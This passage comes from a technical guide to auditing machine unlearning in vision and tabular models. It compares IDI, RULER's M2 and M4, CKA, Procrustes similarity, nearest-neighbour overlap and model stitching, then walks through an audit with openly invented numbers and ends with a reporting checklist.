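Suppose the sums of mutual information are 1.35 bits for the original model, 1.20 for the unlearned model and 1.05 for the retrained model. IDI is then (1.20 − 1.05)/(1.35 − 1.05) = 0.5, halfway between the original model's 1 and the retrained model's 0.

Jeon and colleagues estimate the information at a layer by freezing the network up to that point, resetting the later layers to random weights and training them to identify forget-set images. The training objective gives a lower bound on the mutual information. They apply this only to the last few blocks, since earlier layers barely differ between the original and retrained models. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the calculation takes less than five minutes, not counting the retraining.

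For one forgotten CIFAR-10 class, IDI was 0.94 for SalUn, 0.83 for random labeling, 0.33 for gradient ascent and −0.06 for SCRUB. The new heads trained on 2% of the data gave similar results. They correctly classified more than 82% of the forgotten class for both SalUn and random labeling.

Gao and colleagues object that IDI and CKA need a retrained model, which takes a lot of compute to produce. Jeon and colleagues reply that any other unlearned model can serve as the reference for IDI. A score of zero then means only that the model matches that reference, which may have forgotten little.

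IDI does not measure quality. A network with random weights, which has learned nothing at all, scored −1.28 on CIFAR-10 and −2.96 on CIFAR-100. Jeon and colleagues treat these scores as a strength of the measure, since such a network has learned nothing about the forget set. Because IDI sums over layers, too much information at one layer can also cancel too little at another and hide the problem. IDI also does not test whether the features distinguish one forgotten class from another, because $Y$ only separates forgotten from retained images.

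#### RULER's two measures

CKA and IDI each describe a whole set of inputs, whereas a deletion request may concern one person's records. Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, therefore use measures that start from individual records. Their $M_2$ requires a retrained model. With $h_u(x)$ and $h_r(x)$ for the features of record $x$ in the unlearned and retrained models, and $D_f$ and $D_r$ for the forget and retain sets,

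$$M_2=\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in D_f}\cos\bigl(h_u(x),h_r(x)\bigr)-\operatorname*{median}_{x\in D_r}\cos\bigl(h_u(x),h_r(x)\bigr).$$

The target is zero, where the unlearned model matches the retrained model as closely on forgotten records as on retained ones. A negative value suggests that a trace of the forgotten records remains.

Cosma and Finke tested gradient ascent, NegGrad+, fine-tuning and SCRUB on ten datasets of tabular records, removing 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. All four methods passed the usual output tests on average. $M_2$ was negative in all 12 combinations of method and share removed, and significantly so in ten. But the values were tiny, between −0.0008 and −0.0047, and using the mean instead of the median for retained records reversed the sign in five of the 12. Rotating the features changes $M_2$ but not CKA, so the original and retrained models must start from the same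 random weights when $M_2$ is used.

Their other measure, $M_4$, needs only the unlearned model and the data:

1. For each forgotten record, find the most similar retained record and note the cosine similarity.
2. For each retained record, do the same with the other retained records.
3. Compute the share of retained records whose similarity is no higher than the forgotten record's, and average this share over the forget set.

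Cosma and Finke take 0.5 as the target for $M_4$, because a forgotten record should look like a typical retained one. They read higher values as a remaining trace and lower values as a sign that unlearning moved the records too far away. They trained a ResNet-18 to classify the gender of faces, then chose forget sets containing every photograph of certain people. When those photographs made up 1% of the data, $M_4$ was 0.94 before unlearning. Gradient ascent and fine-tuning left it between 0.70 and 0.91 across the three forget-set sizes, while SCRUB lowered it to 0.24 at the smallest size.

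The target of 0.5 is an assumption. In the tabular experiments, the retrained and unlearned models had similar $M_4$ distributions, even on datasets where the values were well above 0.5. Cosma and Finke attribute these deviations to the geometry of the data. When a retrained model exists, its $M_4$ is a better target than 0.5. Without one, an unusual value is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model retains information about someone.

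### What other similarity measures add

The four photographs from earlier show how other measures differ from CKA. An engineer either deletes the second feature, which separates day from night, or multiplies it by 10.

| Measure | Second feature deleted | Second feature multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.994 | 0.199 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.949 | 0.575 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors, k = 1 | 1 | 0 |
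| Stitching accuracy, animal or vehicle | 100% | 100% |
| Stitching accuracy, day or night | 50% | 100% |

**Orthogonal Procrustes** gives low-variance directions more weight than CKA does, so its score fell further than CKA's after the deletion, as it did in Ding and colleagues' experiment. The table gives 1 minus half the squared Procrustes distance, so 1 is a perfect match. Like CKA, the score does not show which tasks a lost direction affects.

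**Mutual nearest neighbors** is the average share of an input's k nearest neighbors that are the same in both models. It is useful when people use the encoder for image search, but in the example it did not detect the deletion at all. The score also depends on the number of inputs. With k fixed, adding inputs brings the nearest neighbors closer, so the score depends on finer details and often falls. *From Plato to Aristotle* reports that the overlap stays roughly stable if k grows in proportion to the number of inputs, for example 10 neighbors among 1,000 inputs and 100 among 10,000. Reports of the score should therefore include both k and the number of inputs.

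Model stitching passes the unlearned model's features through a trained linear layer into the original model's later layers, to test whether those layers can still use them. In the example, this is the only measure that separates the harmful edit from the harmless one, and it does so only because the test includes a day-or-night task.

The result depends on how the auditor trains the linear layer. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* warns that training it to produce correct labels can be too forgiving, because the layer can exploit quirks of the later network. Training it to reproduce the original features can be too strict, because it also penalizes errors in directions that the later layers ignore. Networks can also stitch together well even when they rely on different clues in an image. To address this, the study replaces each training image with an artificial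 one, made from random noise, that has almost the same features in the first network. The auditor trains the linear layer on these images and tests the combined network on real ones. If the second network relies on clues that the first one ignores, the combined network's answers agree less with the second network's own.

### Reading CKA and task scores together

In the table below, CKA is high if the unlearned model is at least as similar to the original as retrained models are on the same inputs. A task score is high if it differs from the original model's score by no more than a margin the auditor chose beforehand.

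| CKA | Task score | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Unlearning changed little that the task depends on | Test whether the forgotten information remains |
| High | Low | The features lost a low-variance direction, the comparison inputs do not resemble the task, or a small sample inflated the score | Compute debiased CKA on the task's own images, and measure how well a linear map recovers each principal component |
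| Low | High | The forget set moved, a few inputs became outliers, or features became stretched or noisy | Recompute CKA without outliers and on each set separately, then try k-NN and a probe with few labels |
| Low | Low | Unlearning damaged the features, or removing the data would have hurt this task anyway | Compare the task score with a retrained model's, then find the first layer where CKA falls |

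The ImageNet results from Lee and colleagues illustrate three of these rows. DELETE had a high CKA and a high task score, SCRUB combined a low CKA with good accuracy on birds, and SalUn was low on both. DUCK came closest to combining a high CKA with a low task score, losing five points on birds at a CKA of 0.90.

### Testing whether CKA predicts quality

An auditor who wants to use CKA as a shortcut should first check that it works for the network and tasks at hand.

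1. Produce at least 30 unlearned checkpoints from separate runs, varying the method, its strength and the random seed.
2. Decide what counts as a collapsed model before looking at any CKA scores. One possible rule is a retained accuracy below 80% of the original's.
3. Measure CKA and every task score for each checkpoint, using the same inputs throughout.
4. Calculate the rank correlation for each task, once with all the checkpoints and once without the collapsed ones.
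5. Calculate the same correlations with retained accuracy in place of CKA. If retained accuracy predicts task scores just as well, CKA adds nothing as a predictor.
6. Choose a CKA threshold using all the methods but one, then count how many damaged checkpoints from the remaining method it misses. Repeat this for each method.

The collapsed models need to be treated separately because they can create most of the correlation between CKA and downstream accuracy. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with random ImageNet classes, adding the collapsed SalUn and random labeling models raises the correlation from −0.38 to 0.30 on birds, from 0.50 to 0.75 on Office-Home and from 0.59 to 0.79 on DomainNet. Detecting collapse is useful but doesn't require CKA, because retained accuracy also drops.

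A correlation has to exceed about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level with eight independent models, but only about 0.36 with 30. Even with 30, a measured correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% interval from roughly 0.3 to 0.8. Several checkpoints from one training run are not independent, so an auditor who includes them should resample whole runs when calculating the interval.

### A worked audit

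The numbers in this example are invented. A company has a ResNet-18 that recognizes 100 kinds of household object and must remove ten of them from the model. Two other teams use the frozen encoder, one to identify flowers and the other to sort fabrics. The auditor trains five models without the ten classes and compares them with the unlearned model, computing debiased CKA at the last layer before the head.

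| Measure | Original | Five retrained models | Unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA with the original, 10,000 unrelated photographs | 1 | 0.88–0.90 | 0.95 |
| CKA with the original, forgotten classes | 1 | 0.70–0.74 | 0.86 |
| Retained classes, own head | 76.0% | 76.1–76.8% | 74.2% |
| Retained classes, new head | 76.1% | 75.2–75.9% | 75.8% |
| Forgotten classes, own head | 75.0% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Forgotten classes, new head | 75.3% | 58–61% | 72.5% |
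| Flower probe | 84.1% | 83.6–84.5% | 77.9% |
| Fabric probe | 68.0% | 67.5–68.6% | 68.2% |
| IDI | 1 | About 0 | 0.71 |

The CKA of 0.95 on unrelated photographs has a 95% interval of 0.946 to 0.953, so the unlearned model's features are clearly closer to the original model's than those of the retrained models are. Accuracy has not changed on fabrics but has fallen by 6.2 points on flowers. With 4,000 test photographs, the margin of error for a difference between two models is under two points, so chance does not explain the loss.

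The unlearned model has high CKA but a low task score. On the flower photographs, its CKA with the original is 0.78, compared with 0.84 to 0.87 for the retrained models. The auditor then fits a linear map from each model's features to the original's. The unlearned model's map explains only 12% of the variance in the original's 31st principal component, while each retrained model's map explains at least 64%. To test whether this component matters, the auditor deletes it from the original model's features and trains the flower probe again. Accuracy falls to 78.5%, so losing that one component is enough to cause most of the unlearned model's loss in accuracy.

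After brief fine-tuning on flowers, the unlearned model reaches 88.0% and the original 88.4%. The flower team could therefore switch to the unlearned model if it fine-tuned the whole network, but not if it kept the encoder frozen. The fabric team can switch immediately.

The unlearning needs more work, because a new head recognizes 72.5% of images from the forgotten classes, far above the retrained models' range, and IDI is 0.71. The company's head also needs adjusting, since a new one recovers most of the 1.8 points the classifier lost on the retained classes.

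### What to report

A reader needs the following information to interpret a CKA score after unlearning:

- the reference model, how many retrained models there were, and the weights and training stages they started from
- the comparison inputs, with separate scores for the forget set, the retain set, both together and images from outside the original task
- the layer, the exact point within it, and for language models the choice of token or average
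- the estimator, including the kernel, whether it is debiased, and any scaling or clipping of the features
- the number of inputs and features
- a confidence interval over inputs, and separately the range across retrained models
- the baselines, including how similar the original model is to the retrained models and how similar those are to each other
- the score on each downstream task for the original, unlearned and retrained models, with the deployed head's accuracy listed separately from a new head's
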